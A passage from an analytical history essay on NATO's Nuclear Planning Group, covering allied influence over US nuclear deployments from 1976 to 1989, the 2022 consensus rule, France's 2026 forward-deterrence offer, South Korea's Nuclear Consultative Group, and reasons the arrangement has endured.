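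The Germans also shaped the terms. In October 1978 they told the Americans that they would host missiles only if other countries did too. They also wanted an offer of arms talks to accompany the missiles, partly to make them acceptable at home. British officials thought the Germans had overreacted and worried that talks would become an excuse not to deploy. NATO's final decision nevertheless combined the missiles with an offer of talks and spread the cruise missiles among several countries.

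The High Level Group supplied much of the detail. In April 1979 the NPG's ministers endorsed its report as a basis for further work, and the Pentagon built its own plan on the report's criteria. These were that the weapons should be able to reach Soviet territory, be mainly on land, and include both ballistic and cruise missiles. The Defense Department's *US Proposal for NATO Long-Range TNF Modernization* (1979) put the cost at about $4.9 billion over the life of the programme, of which $164 million would come from NATO's common fund for construction. The Americans would buy the missiles unless a host chose a dual-key arrangement, so the allies had a good deal of influence over a programme that the United States would mostly pay for.

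However, some of the allied pressure had begun in Washington. Rumsfeld had used the word "Eurostrategic" at an NPG meeting before the Germans took it up. The three State Department officials also complained that some people in the Pentagon had campaigned intensely to convince the Germans that they faced a new threat. This makes it harder to say that German advice overcame American opinion, because the German position already had American supporters.

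The same thing happened over the arms talks. Geiger's *Controversies Over the Double Zero Option* describes how Schmidt's government lobbied throughout 1981 for the "zero option", under which NATO would cancel its missiles if the Soviet Union scrapped its own. Reagan adopted it that November. Hardliners in the Pentagon also favoured it, because they expected the Soviets to refuse.

### The Pershing Ia missiles, 1987

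By 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union were close to a missile treaty, and Helmut Kohl, who had succeeded Schmidt in 1982, disliked its emerging terms. His Christian Democrats accepted the removal of missiles with ranges above 1,000 kilometres. They objected when the Soviets proposed, and the Americans favoured, also removing those with ranges of 500 to 1,000 kilometres. Most of the remaining missiles could then have hit little except the two German states.

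Kohl's party looked for support in London and Paris. At the NPG's meeting in Stavanger in May, the British defence secretary said that Britain would accept the second zero on certain conditions, which left West Germany as the main obstacle to a common NATO position. Kohl's government accepted the second zero on 1 June. The allies then adopted a communiqué that repeated the German coalition's wording almost exactly. According to Geiger, Reagan also promised Kohl a NATO disarmament plan that would include talks on the shortest-range missiles.

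That left 72 Pershing Ia missiles, which belonged to West Germany and carried American warheads under a dual-key arrangement. The Soviets demanded that these be eliminated too. American officials repeatedly refused, and Reagan told Kohl in June that the question was "off the table". But American negotiators in Geneva let German diplomats see that they would like West Germany to solve the problem. The German ambassador in Washington warned that George Shultz, the secretary of state, might give up the missiles to get the treaty.

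In August the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, suggested privately that the Germans make the offer themselves. Hans-Dietrich Genscher, the West German foreign minister, persuaded Kohl to do so. Genscher's small Liberal party, part of Kohl's coalition, already wanted to give up the missiles. On 26 August Kohl announced that West Germany would dismantle them if the treaty came into force. He had not consulted the NATO allies, and this time the Americans were surprised.

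A speaker from the West German peace movement told the American broadcaster WGBH that the decision was a victory for protest, and that she believed the Americans had also pressed Kohl. Geiger's account attributes the decision mainly to the Soviets and Genscher, and gives American impatience a smaller role. The United States never formally broke its promise, because it let West Germany give up the missiles first. Kohl yielded to several people at once, and the Americans got what they needed without asking for it publicly.

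### The short-range missile, 1989

The INF Treaty left both sides with missiles that had ranges under 500 kilometres. The Americans wanted to replace NATO's ageing Lance, which had a range of about 80 miles, with a missile that could reach nearly 300. The Nuclear Planning Group had already agreed that NATO's short-range missiles needed modernising, and Britain strongly supported the plan. The West Germans wanted to postpone the decision and negotiate with the Soviets. Kohl faced an election in 1990, and Gorbachev was popular with German voters.

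The ministers put the decision off at the NPG's meeting in April 1989. The Los Angeles Times' *NATO Puts Off New Missiles in Bow to Bonn* reported that they had informally agreed in advance to choose and deploy a replacement from 1991 or 1992. Dick Cheney, the new American defence secretary, had ruled out talks on short-range missiles, and the Pentagon went on developing the weapon. George Younger, his British counterpart, told the Commons in May that the ministers had unanimously reaffirmed the need to keep NATO's weapons up to date. A Labour member said in the same exchange that the decision was in doubt (Hansard, 1989).

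A NATO summit that month postponed the decision to 1992, and Bush announced in May 1990 that he would not pursue the missile. By then the Berlin Wall had fallen and the missile's most likely targets were in countries that were leaving the Soviet bloc, so German advice explains the delay but only part of the outcome. Kohl and Genscher had argued that they had earned some understanding by taking the 1983 missiles, accepting the treaty and giving up the Pershing Ias. Those concessions seem to have given them a claim on the Americans that a seat in the NPG alone would not have.

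### Four decisions the allies did not shape

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, Kennedy secretly promised the Soviets to remove the Jupiter missiles from Turkey. Neither the allies nor most of his government knew. According to the National Security Archive's *The Cuban Missile Crisis Cover-Up*, he misled three former presidents, telling Harry Truman that he had rejected the trade.

The Jupiters in Italy were to go as well, and the United States needed both host countries' help to remove the missiles. Over the following months, American officials persuaded the Italian and Turkish governments to accept the withdrawal but did not tell them about the bargain. The Italians had mixed feelings and some suspicions. The Turkish military was reluctant and, according to Burr and Nuti's *The Jupiter Missiles and the Endgame of the Cuban Missile Crisis*, needed special incentives. American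 crews dismantled the missiles in April 1963. The two governments were consulted, in a sense, about a decision that the president had already promised the Soviet Union he would carry out.

In October 1973, during the war between Israel and its Arab neighbours, American leaders feared that Soviet troops would intervene. Early on 25 October Kissinger and the defence secretary, James Schlesinger, raised the alert level of American forces around the world, including those in Europe. Allied ambassadors complained to Rumsfeld, then the American ambassador to NATO, that they had received no advance notice. About a week later, a memorandum in the files of the CIA (1973) noted that the allies still did not fully understand what had led to the alert. They also resented being asked for support after the Americans had made decisions alone.

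Both sides were angry. Most European allies had refused to let American aircraft carrying supplies to Israel use their bases or airspace, and the National Security Archive quotes Kissinger calling the West European governments "jackals". In June 1974 the allies signed a declaration that promised frank and timely consultation and acknowledged that events elsewhere in the world could affect them.

On 23 March 1983 Reagan announced a research programme on defences he hoped would make nuclear missiles obsolete. His defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, had spent that day and the previous one at an NPG meeting in Portugal, yet allied governments had at most a few hours' notice. Much of Reagan's administration had learned of the plan only days earlier. The allies worried that a shielded United States might care less about Europe, and that a Soviet shield would weaken the British and French deterrents.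 Genscher doubted the defences would work and thought they might upset the balance between East and West. In December 1984 Margaret Thatcher got Reagan to agree that deploying such defences, as opposed to researching them, would be a matter for negotiation.

At Reykjavik in October 1986 Reagan and Gorbachev came close to agreeing to abolish all their nuclear weapons. Reagan had offered to eliminate ballistic missiles within ten years, which would have included the Trident missiles Britain was buying from the United States. He had not consulted the allies about either proposal, although NATO's strategy depended on nuclear weapons. The talks failed over missile defence. Less than two weeks later the NPG's ministers approved the guidelines on nuclear use that had taken the allies most of two decades to finish.

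Thatcher later said she had felt as if an earthquake were beneath her feet. She flew to see Reagan in November and came back with a joint statement that reaffirmed nuclear deterrence and Trident and left out the abolition of ballistic missiles. This is some evidence that allies could get a decision changed after the event. But she led a nuclear power and was unusually close to Reagan, so a Dutch or Belgian prime minister would probably have got less.

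### Time and territory

The time available for consultation does not explain every case of allied influence. The allies had influence over buying and stationing weapons, which took years, but not over the 1973 alert, which took hours. Yet no crisis forced Reagan to give his 1983 speech that week, and he could have told the NPG beforehand. He had no practical need to, because starting a research programme in the United States did not require anyone else's land or money.

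| Decision | Time available | Did the Americans need an ally to act or agree? | Effect of allied views |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warheads in Europe, 1976 | Months | No | Helped to stall a Pentagon plan |
| Neutron bomb, 1977–78 | Ten months | Yes, to deploy it | Helped to keep it out of Europe |
| New missiles, 1979 | About two years | Yes | Led to the deployment and shaped its terms |
| Pershing Ia, 1987 | Four months | Yes, West Germany owned them | Kohl gave them up under pressure |
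| Short-range missile, 1989 | Years | Yes | Delayed it |
| Jupiters, 1962 | Days | Not to make the promise, only to carry it out | None on the promise |
| Alert, 1973 | Hours | No | None |
| Missile defence speech, 1983 | Weeks | No | None on the speech; some on later policy |
| Reykjavik, 1986 | Two days of talks | No | None at the summit; some afterwards |

The Americans usually listened when they needed an ally. The main exception is the promise to remove the Jupiters from Turkey, which they could make before arranging the removal. Allies could sometimes refuse in a crisis too, as some did during the 1973 airlift to Israel, but the Americans got round them by flying through Portugal's Azores.

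The decision to fire nuclear weapons would have been the fastest of all, and most of the weapons were already in place. The allies' influence over which missiles came to Europe is therefore poor evidence that they would have had much say over the missiles' use. The best they could do was settle some of the question in advance, as the British and Germans had tried to do with the 1969 guidelines.

### The power to refuse

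All this might mean that the NPG itself did very little. A host country could keep American weapons off its soil whether or not it sat on a committee, though it could not veto their use. A meeting of NATO ambassadors on 28 November 1979, two weeks before the missile decision, supports this objection well. Denmark, which did not accept nuclear weapons on its soil in peacetime and so had no consent to withhold, proposed a six-month postponement, and nobody backed it. The Netherlands, which was supposed to take cruise missiles, proposed separating production from deployment. The Americans rejected that as well, but because the Dutch could still refuse to host the missiles, they were able to put off their own decision for two years.

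The power to refuse, however, would not have got the missiles built, since the Germans were asking for more protection and the administration was reluctant, and it does not explain the German paper of 1976. In both cases the Germans had to persuade the Americans, and the NPG gave them regular opportunities to do so with American officials who were obliged to reply. The High Level Group also helped settle a bargain in which each host wanted to know what the others would accept. But the Germans stated their main condition in a private meeting with the Americans, so the same bargain might have been possible without the group, though more slowly.

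Sometimes an ally could refuse, but the consequences might be too serious. In 1987 Kohl could have kept the Pershing Ia missiles, which belonged to West Germany, but he might have wrecked a treaty that most West Germans wanted. In 1989 postponing the new missile caused some American irritation, but most of his voters supported him.

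## NATO allies and South Korea since 2022

The Nuclear Planning Group still meets, and on paper its members now have a stronger right than the allies as a whole won during the Cold War. In 1968 the Americans firmly opposed giving the allies a collective veto over nuclear use. In February 2022, the month Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, NATO published a factsheet that seems to grant one. Under the text Majnemer quotes, NATO can undertake a nuclear mission only after "explicit political approval" by the group and authorisation by the US president and the British prime minister. According to NATO's description of the group, updated in May 2026, it decides by consensus, so any one of its 31 member governments, which exclude France, could refuse.

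If each government has a 95 per cent chance of consenting in time, as assumed earlier, the chance that all of them do falls from 49 per cent with fourteen governments to 20 per cent with 31. Majnemer doubts that even a Russian nuclear strike would guarantee consensus, because some allies might think a conventional response more moral or more useful. If the rule really required unanimous consent, as it seems to, American bombs in Europe would deter very little.

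### The bombs and the crews

The number of weapons is now small. Clapp (2026), in *Nuclear deterrence in Europe and the French 'forward deterrence' initiative*, a briefing for the European Parliament, cites an estimate of 100 to 120 American bombs at six air bases in five countries. Italy has two of the bases, and Belgium, Germany, the Netherlands and Turkey have one each. Britain may be a sixth host. Clapp cites media reports that American weapons, absent since 2008 or earlier, returned to Lakenheath, in England, in July 2025. Kamp treats the return as fact and counts Britain as a host again.

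The bombs in Europe make up roughly 3 per cent of the US stockpile of about 3,700 warheads. According to Majnemer, American aircraft, rather than the host countries' own crews, would carry the 20 to 30 bombs at Incirlik in Turkey, as well as those at Aviano. She uses an estimate of about 100 bombs in Europe, which would put between 40 and 60 per cent of them at those two bases. Turkey does not let the United States keep the necessary aircraft at Incirlik permanently, so in a crisis American crews would have to fly in to collect the bombs or ship them elsewhere first.

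The host countries have shown no sign of wanting the weapons to leave. Clapp describes extensive work on storage vaults, shelters and communications at the bases, and allies are replacing their ageing Tornado and F-16 aircraft with F-35As that can carry the new version of the bomb. Britain, which has independent nuclear weapons, also plans to buy F-35As and join the sharing mission. Its pilots, like Belgium's, would then be able to drop American bombs, but only if an American president released them.

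### What an ally could actually stop

Majnemer distinguishes between an ally being promised a veto and having the practical means to enforce one. Only the United States has positive control, because it keeps custody of the bombs, which have coded locks. The question is whether an ally could stop a president who had decided to use them.

An ally that hosts no American nuclear weapons could do very little if a president used them without the approval of NATO's Nuclear Planning Group (NPG). By 2023 the Czech Republic, Denmark, Hungary, Poland and two allies whose identities are unconfirmed had taken on supporting tasks in a nuclear mission, such as refuelling aircraft in midair, reconnaissance and attacking air defences. They could withhold this help, but American forces could do the same jobs themselves, and some of the allies might help anyway, depending on the target. A country such as Portugal,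 which is not on the list, would have no such help to withhold.

A host can also order its own pilots to stay on the ground, close its airspace, or obstruct American aircraft and personnel at the base. The president could respond by withholding the bombs from the host's pilots and sending American aircraft to collect the weapons. To stop that, the host would have to physically obstruct its main protector during a war, and Majnemer thinks it is unclear whether any host would be willing or able to do that. The British government faced the same problem with cruise missiles in 1983.

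The factsheet concerned NATO missions and nuclear sharing, so a president who expected the NPG to refuse could also avoid a confrontation by using submarines or bombers from outside Europe. The 2022 rule therefore gives allies, at best, a say over whether their own territory and forces take part. That say is still useful, because a host country risks retaliation.

Hosts also have more reason to refuse than they did in the Cold War. None of the five host countries is on NATO's eastern front line. Germany no longer expects a rapid invasion, so its government would probably worry more about being dragged into a nuclear exchange than about being abandoned. Poland and the Baltic states are closer to Russia and have pushed for the weapons to stay in Europe. West Germany once had both fears at the same time, but they now tend to belong to different governments, which can block each other.

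### Approval without guidelines

Kamp wrote in November 2025 that the final decision still rests solely with the nuclear powers and that vetoes by individual members "remain inconceivable". This is hard to reconcile with NATO's factsheet unless he is describing what would happen in practice, in which case he and Majnemer largely agree.

More importantly, Kamp argues that NATO has no agreed nuclear strategy. The guidelines that the allies spent almost two decades writing lost most of their significance when the Cold War ended, and in 1999 NATO announced that it had ended its standing peacetime nuclear plans. Its last public document on nuclear strategy, from 2012, did not cover the purpose of nuclear use, when NATO might consider it or how the allies would consult. In the autumn of 2022, when there were signs that Russia might use a nuclear weapon in Ukraine, the United States threatened "catastrophic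 consequences" and hinted at a conventional response. According to Kamp, NATO as a whole did not seriously consider what it would do.

NATO no longer rehearses the political procedures for deciding to use nuclear weapons. During the Cold War, officials practised them in exercises every two years, but NATO dropped these at the end of the 1980s. Its current annual exercise, Steadfast Noon, covers only the military side, such as handling bombs and loading aircraft.

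In one respect the allies are therefore worse off than in 1969, when they had just agreed on guidelines. NPG members today have a right to approve or refuse nuclear use but no agreed criteria for deciding. If the question came up, ministers would have to debate what nuclear weapons are for while deciding whether to use one.

NATO allies would at least have more time to consult than they had in the Cold War, because Kamp no longer expects Russian armies to advance across Europe fast enough to force an early decision. He also thinks NATO would hardly ever need to fire nuclear weapons at targets on its own territory, which removes the strongest reason the West Germans had for wanting a say. He would keep the Cold War consultation procedures, give priority to countries that host the weapons or supply aircraft, and include France.

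### Three beliefs about the United States

Since allies cannot enforce their right of refusal, Majnemer argues that the arrangement rests on trust, which she divides into three beliefs:

- that the United States will not act outside its allies' core security interests
- that it will honour its agreements on nuclear use and consultation
- that it will keep the weapons on foreign soil secure

She wrote in 2025, a few months into Donald Trump's second term, and thought his administration had given allies reason to doubt all three. Trump had cut off military aid to Ukraine and repeatedly threatened the sovereignty of Canada and Greenland. He had suggested that an ally's protection should depend on its defence spending. His administration had fired and then rehired staff at the agency that looks after American nuclear warheads, and senior officials had discussed attack plans on Signal, a commercial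 messaging app.

The 2022 rule depends most directly on the second belief, because only an American promise backs the rule. The allies had reason to doubt American promises to consult after the 1973 alert and after Reykjavik, but they kept the weapons both times. So a loss of trust need not end the arrangement, although the allies then did not have to wonder whether an American president might take territory from one of them.

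Majnemer thinks the present allies may well keep quiet too. They might fear that questions about procedure would seem ungrateful to Washington and lead it to withdraw troops and weapons. If so, their silence will be as hard to interpret as allied silence was in the 1960s.

### Opinion in the host countries

Opinion polls avoid part of this problem, because voters do not have to worry about offending the Americans. Majnemer cites a poll published in March 2025, two months after Trump returned to office, which found a "dramatic decline" in several NATO countries in trust that the United States would keep its defence commitments. The timing suggests that people were reacting to the new administration, so the poll is better evidence of opinion at that moment than of how people viewed the arrangement itself.

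She also cites a 2023 study of German and Dutch attitudes by Michal Onderco, Michal Smetana and Tom Etienne. It found that pro-nuclear attitudes had risen in both countries since the invasion of Ukraine, but that a majority in each still opposed nuclear use, even in response to a Russian nuclear strike. Both countries host American bombs that their own pilots would deliver, so a German or Dutch government asked to approve a mission might have to defy most of its voters. People might answer differently after an actual attack, but a government deciding in advance what to tell the NPG would have only their present answers.

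Most Germans do not want a bomb of their own either. Henke's *Germany's new old nuclear dilemma* gives 64 per cent against and 31 per cent in favour. She names no pollster or date, but she describes Friedrich Merz as chancellor, so the essay dates from May 2025 or later. More Germans support nuclear cooperation with France. Open Nuclear Network's *Webinar Recap* reports that this support has risen from about half of respondents to more than 70 per cent in some recent polls. It adds that the support may be for "discussions in that direction", which people can favour without having decided what they want from them.

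### Allies asking for a larger role

Poland already has a seat in the NPG and a supporting role in nuclear missions, and its government wants more. On 27 August 2026, in response to remarks by one of his deputies, the defence minister, Władysław Kosiniak-Kamysz, said that Poland remained interested in NATO's nuclear sharing (Wirtualna Polska's *Polska chce nuklearnego parasola?* (2026)). The next day the president's office criticised the government for rejecting the hosting of allied nuclear weapons, according to the headline of Notes From Poland's *Polish president's office criticises government for rejecting hosting of allied nuclear weapons* (2026). In October the minister went further and said that Poland planned to join the American sharing programme and develop its dialogue with France (Kommersant's *В Польше заявили о намерении участвовать в ядерных программах США и Франции* (2026)).

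These statements conflict less than they seem to, because a country can take part in nuclear sharing without hosting the weapons. Polish pilots, for example, could train to deliver American bombs that stayed in Germany. But the Polish president and government evidently disagree about how far to go, and the United States would have to approve any arrangement.

Two other countries near Russia are moving to remove legal obstacles to having nuclear weapons on their territory. Clapp reports that Finland's parliament voted in June 2026 to lift its ban on facilitating NATO nuclear weapons there. In July, Lithuania's parliamentary parties agreed to seek to amend the country's constitutional ban, which requires a two-thirds majority in two separate votes. The Lithuanian president said there were no immediate plans to host nuclear weapons.

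These governments want American weapons closer to them, or the option of having them closer, and none appears to be asking for a firmer veto. This suggests that they mainly fear abandonment. A seat in the NPG has not ended that fear for Poland, and it had not ended it for West Germany when it asked for new missiles in the late 1970s.

### The French offer

France has made the most concrete new offer. President Emmanuel Macron announced what he calls forward deterrence at a submarine base in Brittany on 2 March 2026. In *Déclaration de M. Emmanuel Macron, président de la République, sur la dissuasion* (2026), he offered to include partners in French nuclear exercises, let their conventional forces support French nuclear operations, and temporarily deploy French nuclear-capable aircraft on their soil. France would also set up a political-level body with each partner to work on intelligence,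 communications and a shared understanding of how a war might escalate.

Macron also specified what France would not share. The French president alone will make the final decision to use nuclear weapons and control its planning and execution. France will not share the definition of its vital interests, meaning the interests it would use nuclear weapons to defend. Macron offered no guarantee in the strict sense because he thinks a rigid one would lower the nuclear threshold and make France easier to predict. He promised that France would consider its allies' interests in its own deliberations. This resembles NATO's 1968 promise of special weight, but it does not oblige France to ask the allies what their interests are.

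The partners are therefore getting less than NATO's members have. Chatham House's *Macron’s nuclear weapons offer to Europe* (2026) notes that French control over the weapons and the chain of command largely undercut nationalist critics at home, who had warned of a surrender of sovereignty. In the French Ministry for the Armed Forces' *Time for Strategic Clarity*, the armed forces minister, Catherine Vautrin, said that the talks do not involve sharing decision-making authority.

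Even so, allies accepted quickly, and by June nine had agreed to structured talks: Britain, Germany, Belgium, the Netherlands, Denmark, Poland, Sweden, Greece and Norway. The Jerusalem Post's *France works with European nations to increase strength as nuclear deterrent* later put the number at ten. Norway's decision is striking because Norway has traditionally relied on the United States and NATO, and its government insisted that NATO remained the cornerstone of Norwegian security.

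Germany has gone furthest. On the day of the speech, the French and German governments announced a high-ranking nuclear steering group, according to the Greek newspaper To Vima. In July, Nörvenich, an air base near Cologne, temporarily hosted a French Rafale that can carry nuclear weapons, according to *Backed by France, Macron sees Germany as nuclear-deterrence 'vanguard' in Europe* (Höller, 2026). German troops were to join a French nuclear exercise for the first time in 2026, according to RUSI's *Europe Started Talking Nuclear Deterrence. Still Missing*, though the French analyst Héloïse Fayet warned at the Open Nuclear Network's webinar that they might start with something smaller and less visible than Poker, France's main exercise for its nuclear bombers.

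In 1986, West Germany won France's agreement to consult it about French missiles that might land on German soil. Macron now says France has given up any idea of using nuclear weapons on a battlefield, so the Germans have less to fear from French weapons and more reason to wonder whether France would ever fire them to protect Germany. The new consultations do not settle that question, which Macron deliberately leaves open.

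The quick acceptances are weak evidence that consultation satisfies these governments, because they give up little by accepting and keep their seats in the NPG. The Center for Security Studies' *Europe's Changing Nuclear Landscape* (2026) finds that forward deterrence offers no concrete alternative if the American guarantee collapses. French officials cleared their position with the Americans beforehand, knowing that many allies would be reluctant to join openly without American support. Michel Duclos of the Institut Montaigne, whom Clapp cites, thinks the scheme quietly prepares a fallback for some European states in case the American guarantee weakens.

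The French fallback may not last, since it depends on President Macron's policy. *Macron's Nuclear Gamble* (2026), in War on the Rocks, presents it as a race to build a European deterrent before French politics can undo it. France elects a new president in 2027, when Macron cannot stand again.

Britain has not made a comparable offer to non-nuclear allies. Merz has said that Germany should talk to both Britain and France about nuclear deterrence to supplement American protection. But Clapp describes British nuclear cooperation in Europe as limited, bilateral and mostly run through NATO. Britain assigns its nuclear forces to NATO's defence, so allies already discuss them in the NPG, but the prime minister makes the final decision on their use. Britain's closest new arrangement is with France. In July 2025 the two governments opened the possibility of coordinating their deterrents, and the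 following winter senior British officials watched a French nuclear exercise for the first time.

### South Korea's consultative group

South Korea has an American guarantee against a nuclear-armed neighbour, but it has had no American nuclear weapons on its soil since the last were withdrawn in 1991, and its forces would not deliver any. The two governments launched the Nuclear Consultative Group in July 2023 under the Washington Declaration, an agreement between their presidents. The Korea Herald's *S. Korea, US to hold strategic talks on N.K. nuclear deterrence* (2026) describes the group's purpose as making the American commitment to defend South Korea more credible.

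The Nuclear Consultative Group discusses how to strengthen the alliance's nuclear deterrence and its response to an attack. It is led by officials rather than ministers, with a deputy defence minister heading the South Korean side and a deputy assistant secretary heading the American side. This makes it closer in rank to NATO's High Level Group than to its Nuclear Planning Group. The group's published purpose does not give South Korea a right of approval like the one in NATO's factsheet. The American president keeps both positive and negative control.

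The Nuclear Consultative Group has continued through changes of government in both countries, though its statements on North Korea have varied. The statement from a 2025 meeting was the first to leave out North Korea and its denuclearisation, according to *Seúl y Washington reincorporan la desnuclearización norcoreana a un informe nuclear clave* (2026), an EFE report in ABC Color. Either government might have wanted to leave room for talks with the North. At the group's sixth meeting, in Seoul on 11 June 2026, the two sides restored the goal of denuclearisation. They also agreed to continue the group's activities because of North Korea's "evolving nuclear and missile capabilities", according to Prokerala's *South Korea, US reaffirm goal of North Korea denuclearisation* (2026).

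Meanwhile, the threat from North Korea was growing. AsiaOne's *US, South Korea hold nuclear deterrence talks* (2026) links the June meeting to concern that North Korea was expanding its capacity to make weapons-grade material. In the first week of December its leader, Kim Jong-un, paid a state visit to Beijing, and neither he nor President Xi mentioned denuclearisation in their accounts of the talks. The consultative group's seventh meeting is due in Washington on 7 and 8 December.

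Polls found that most South Koreans favoured a national bomb for years before the Nuclear Consultative Group began meeting in July 2023, and still did in 2024 and 2025. Support should have fallen if the group had satisfied them. South Korean experts and officials have generally been less keen than the public, but probably more because a bomb might bring sanctions and damage the alliance than because of anything the group has done.

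### A guarantee that is too credible

Greater belief in the credibility of American nuclear commitments could raise public support for a South Korean bomb, according to Majnemer's summary of a study by Lauren Sukin. The study, published in 2020, three years before the group existed, used South Korean opinion to test the usual assumption that allies want their own weapons because they doubt their protector. If that assumption were right, a body that makes the guarantee more credible should reduce the demand for a bomb.

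Sukin's explanation is the other of the two old fears. South Koreans who are sure that the United States would use nuclear weapons may also worry that it would do so against South Korea's wishes, for instance by escalating a clash that Seoul hoped to contain. A national arsenal would let them "regain control over their nuclear fate".

If this is right, the consultative group could increase the fear of unwanted nuclear use by making the guarantee more believable, which is its stated aim, without giving South Korea any power to stop a strike. It might still help if its meetings persuaded South Koreans that the Americans would listen to them before striking. But most of its work happens in private, and the public sees little more than a joint statement.

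The study is about citizens, and governments do not build bombs just because the public supports it. People can also support a bomb more readily when the question does not mention what it would cost. "Can increase" is a modest claim, since the same public may contain people who fear abandonment and people who fear entrapment, and a more credible guarantee would calm the first group while alarming the second.

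### What the comparison can show

Most South Koreans want a national nuclear bomb, while about two-thirds of Germans reject one. Germany stores American bombs that its own pilots would deliver, whereas South Korea has only consultation. Hosting may explain the difference in opinion, but this comparison alone doesn't establish that it does.

However, German opposition to nuclear weapons predates the NPG's first meeting by about a decade. Henke describes mass protests in the late 1950s and a 1957 manifesto in which leading West German nuclear physicists rejected the weapons. Germany's Nazi past and its wish to reassure its neighbours also weighed against building a bomb, and it now has two friendly nuclear powers nearby, France and Britain. South Korea has no friendly nuclear power in its region besides the United States. North Korea is next door, is enlarging its arsenal and wants the United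 States to accept it as a nuclear state.

Comparing South Korea before and after 2023 avoids most of these differences, because the country and its history stay the same. But other things changed over those years: North Korea's programme grew, and a second Trump administration gave allies new reasons to doubt American promises. Support for a bomb might have risen further without the group, so the polls show only that consultation did not remove the demand for one.

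Poland makes a more useful comparison with the NATO hosts, because it has the same seat in the NPG and, on paper, the same right of approval. It has no American bombs or delivery role, and its government is asking for a larger part in nuclear sharing while the existing hosts are not. That fits the idea that a seat satisfies allies less when nothing physical comes with it. But NATO chose most of its bases when the front line ran through Germany, so the allies with the most to fear today are largely the ones without bombs. Poland is much closer to Russia than the hosts are, so it is hard to tell whether it wants more because it hosts nothing or because of where it is.

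## Why the arrangement lasted

NATO's ministers set up the Nuclear Planning Group in December 1966, and the arrangement has lasted almost sixty years, through the end of the Soviet Union. The group has grown from seven seats to 31 members, which is every ally except France. The allies may have kept the arrangement because they liked it, but other explanations fit the record at least as well.

### Durable and satisfying

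The NPG has clearly lasted, but it is harder to say whether it satisfied anyone. A satisfied ally would keep the arrangement even if it could get something better, and few allies ever had a better offer to turn down.

Betts (2025) writes in *Nervous Allies and Trump* that NATO's non-nuclear members have not made an issue of their lack of control since the 1960s. That is roughly true of joint ownership but too strong in general. In 1972 West Germany was still seeking reassurance about its say, and in 1983 Italy was pressing for some form of dual control. Both governments wanted more than they had, but neither seems to have threatened to leave over it.

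### Fear of war and American troops

According to Betts, the allies went quiet because the danger of war in Europe seemed to recede after the early 1960s and the American military presence came to look permanent.

West Germany is the best test of the first reason, because the same country held the same seat through a calm decade and a tenser one. Its demand for joint ownership faded as the fear of war eased. When the Soviet Union prepared to deploy the SS-20 in the mid-1970s, the West Germans became anxious again, but they wanted new American missiles and did not renew the demand for joint ownership. Lower fear therefore helps to explain why the allies complained less, but not why they kept the bargain when the fear came back.

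South Korea's experience suggests that American troops mattered a great deal, although they belonged to the wider alliance and not to the nuclear bargain. In 1971 South Korea had American nuclear weapons on its soil but no body like the NPG. That year President Nixon withdrew one of the two American divisions there, and President Park Chung-hee secretly ordered a fifteen-year nuclear plan. The Ford administration later stopped South Korea's weapons research through pressure and reassurance, which included keeping a joint military organisation it had planned to abolish. President Carter then announced that he would withdraw the remaining division, but he reversed himself after a long dispute in Washington and a new estimate of North Korea's strength, and South Korea did not build a bomb.

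American nuclear weapons in South Korea did not keep Park from wanting his own when American troops began to leave. West Germany never lost close to half of its American troops, so their presence may account for some of the calm that people credit to the NPG.

### The power to refuse

Denmark and Norway never accepted American nuclear weapons in peacetime, Canada stopped hosting them in 1984, and Greece stopped in 2001, yet all four kept their places in the NPG. This suggests that the arrangement did not depend on a host's power to refuse the weapons. According to Alberque in *NATO's Nuclear Communiqués*, Iceland, which has no army, began attending in 1987, first as an observer. Denmark and Greece sometimes had reservations noted in the group's public statements, so a seat also gave a government an easy way to show its voters that it disagreed.

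An ally evidently did not need bombs on its soil to think a seat in the group worth having. But Denmark and Norway had already refused to host warheads, which protected them better than a seat could against unwanted use from their own soil. Every ally in the group had some power to refuse, so nobody can say how an ally without it would have behaved.

Host countries have to decide again whether to keep their nuclear role whenever their aircraft wear out. In 2020 some leaders of Germany's Social Democrats called for the removal of American nuclear weapons. The defence minister, Annegret Kramp-Karrenbauer, wanted to buy 45 American F-18s to replace the Tornados assigned to carry them, as Kieninger describes. Germany has since chosen the F-35A and kept the role. It could have given up the role by retiring the Tornados without replacing them, so buying new aircraft is fairly strong evidence that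 it wanted to stay.

An ally's refusal could strain the alliance without breaking it. In August 1989, three months after NATO had put off the new short-range missile, President Bush's national security adviser, Brent Scowcroft, still wrote that Germany's rejection of the agreed position was "unprecedented" and threatened the basis of extended deterrence, America's promise to protect others with its nuclear weapons. Bush had got around the dispute through conventional arms control, proposing troop cuts of about 30,000 for NATO and 325,000 for the Soviet side, which would make the missile less necessary.

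### What a seat was worth

Belgium is a good test of whether status helped the arrangement last, because Belgian officials have defended the nuclear role on grounds that have little to do with fighting a war. In *Still a useful myth?*, Desmaele (2025) argues that the allies keep about a hundred bombs, which both supporters and critics consider militarily weak, because the bombs help them manage their relations with one another.

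When the Americans complain that an ally spends too little on defence, a host country can point to its nuclear role, which Desmaele calls "nuclear deflection". Belgium's ambassador to NATO told his parliament in December 2019 that nuclear responsibilities made up for Belgian shortcomings elsewhere. None of the five host countries met NATO's target of spending 2 per cent of national income on defence until 2024. The hosts also belong to an informal "Small Group" of countries involved in nuclear operations. A senior Belgian officer told the newspaper De Morgen that the weapons cost Belgium nothing and gave it "a seat at the table with the big boys".

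The argument has gaps, some of which Desmaele points out. Several allies underspent for years without hosting nuclear weapons, and researchers have not shown that Canada or Greece spent more on conventional forces because the weapons had left. She also doubts how much influence the Small Group has, since the most important informal talks are among the United States, Britain, France and Germany.

Status also loses value when everyone has it. The Dutch fought for a place on McNamara's planning group in 1965 partly because places were scarce, but in 1979 NATO opened the NPG to every member that wanted to join. The allies stayed anyway, so most of them must have valued something besides status, probably the information and the chance to be heard. The Small Group may have given the hosts back some of the distinction that a scarce seat once carried.

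### An unanswered question and an untested promise

NATO deliberately left vague who would decide on nuclear use. *No Annihilation Without Representation* traces this back to 1954, when senior officers approved a draft strategy under which a general alert would carry full authority to use nuclear weapons. The final version did not mention authority.

By the early 1960s, the people who would have had to run a nuclear war disagreed about the rules. General Adolf Heusinger, West Germany's most senior officer, believed SACEUR needed the unanimous approval of the North Atlantic Council. General Lauris Norstad, who was SACEUR, thought the Council would decide once the president had released the weapons, but later hinted that he would have gone directly to the countries concerned. General Maxwell Taylor, the senior American officer, told President Kennedy that the procedures for a Council decision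 "have never been officially defined". When someone asked Norstad's successor during a 1966 exercise what he did with requests to use nuclear weapons, he said he put them on the secretary general's desk. Some of this evidence comes from the historian Timothy Sayle's study of how the NPG began.

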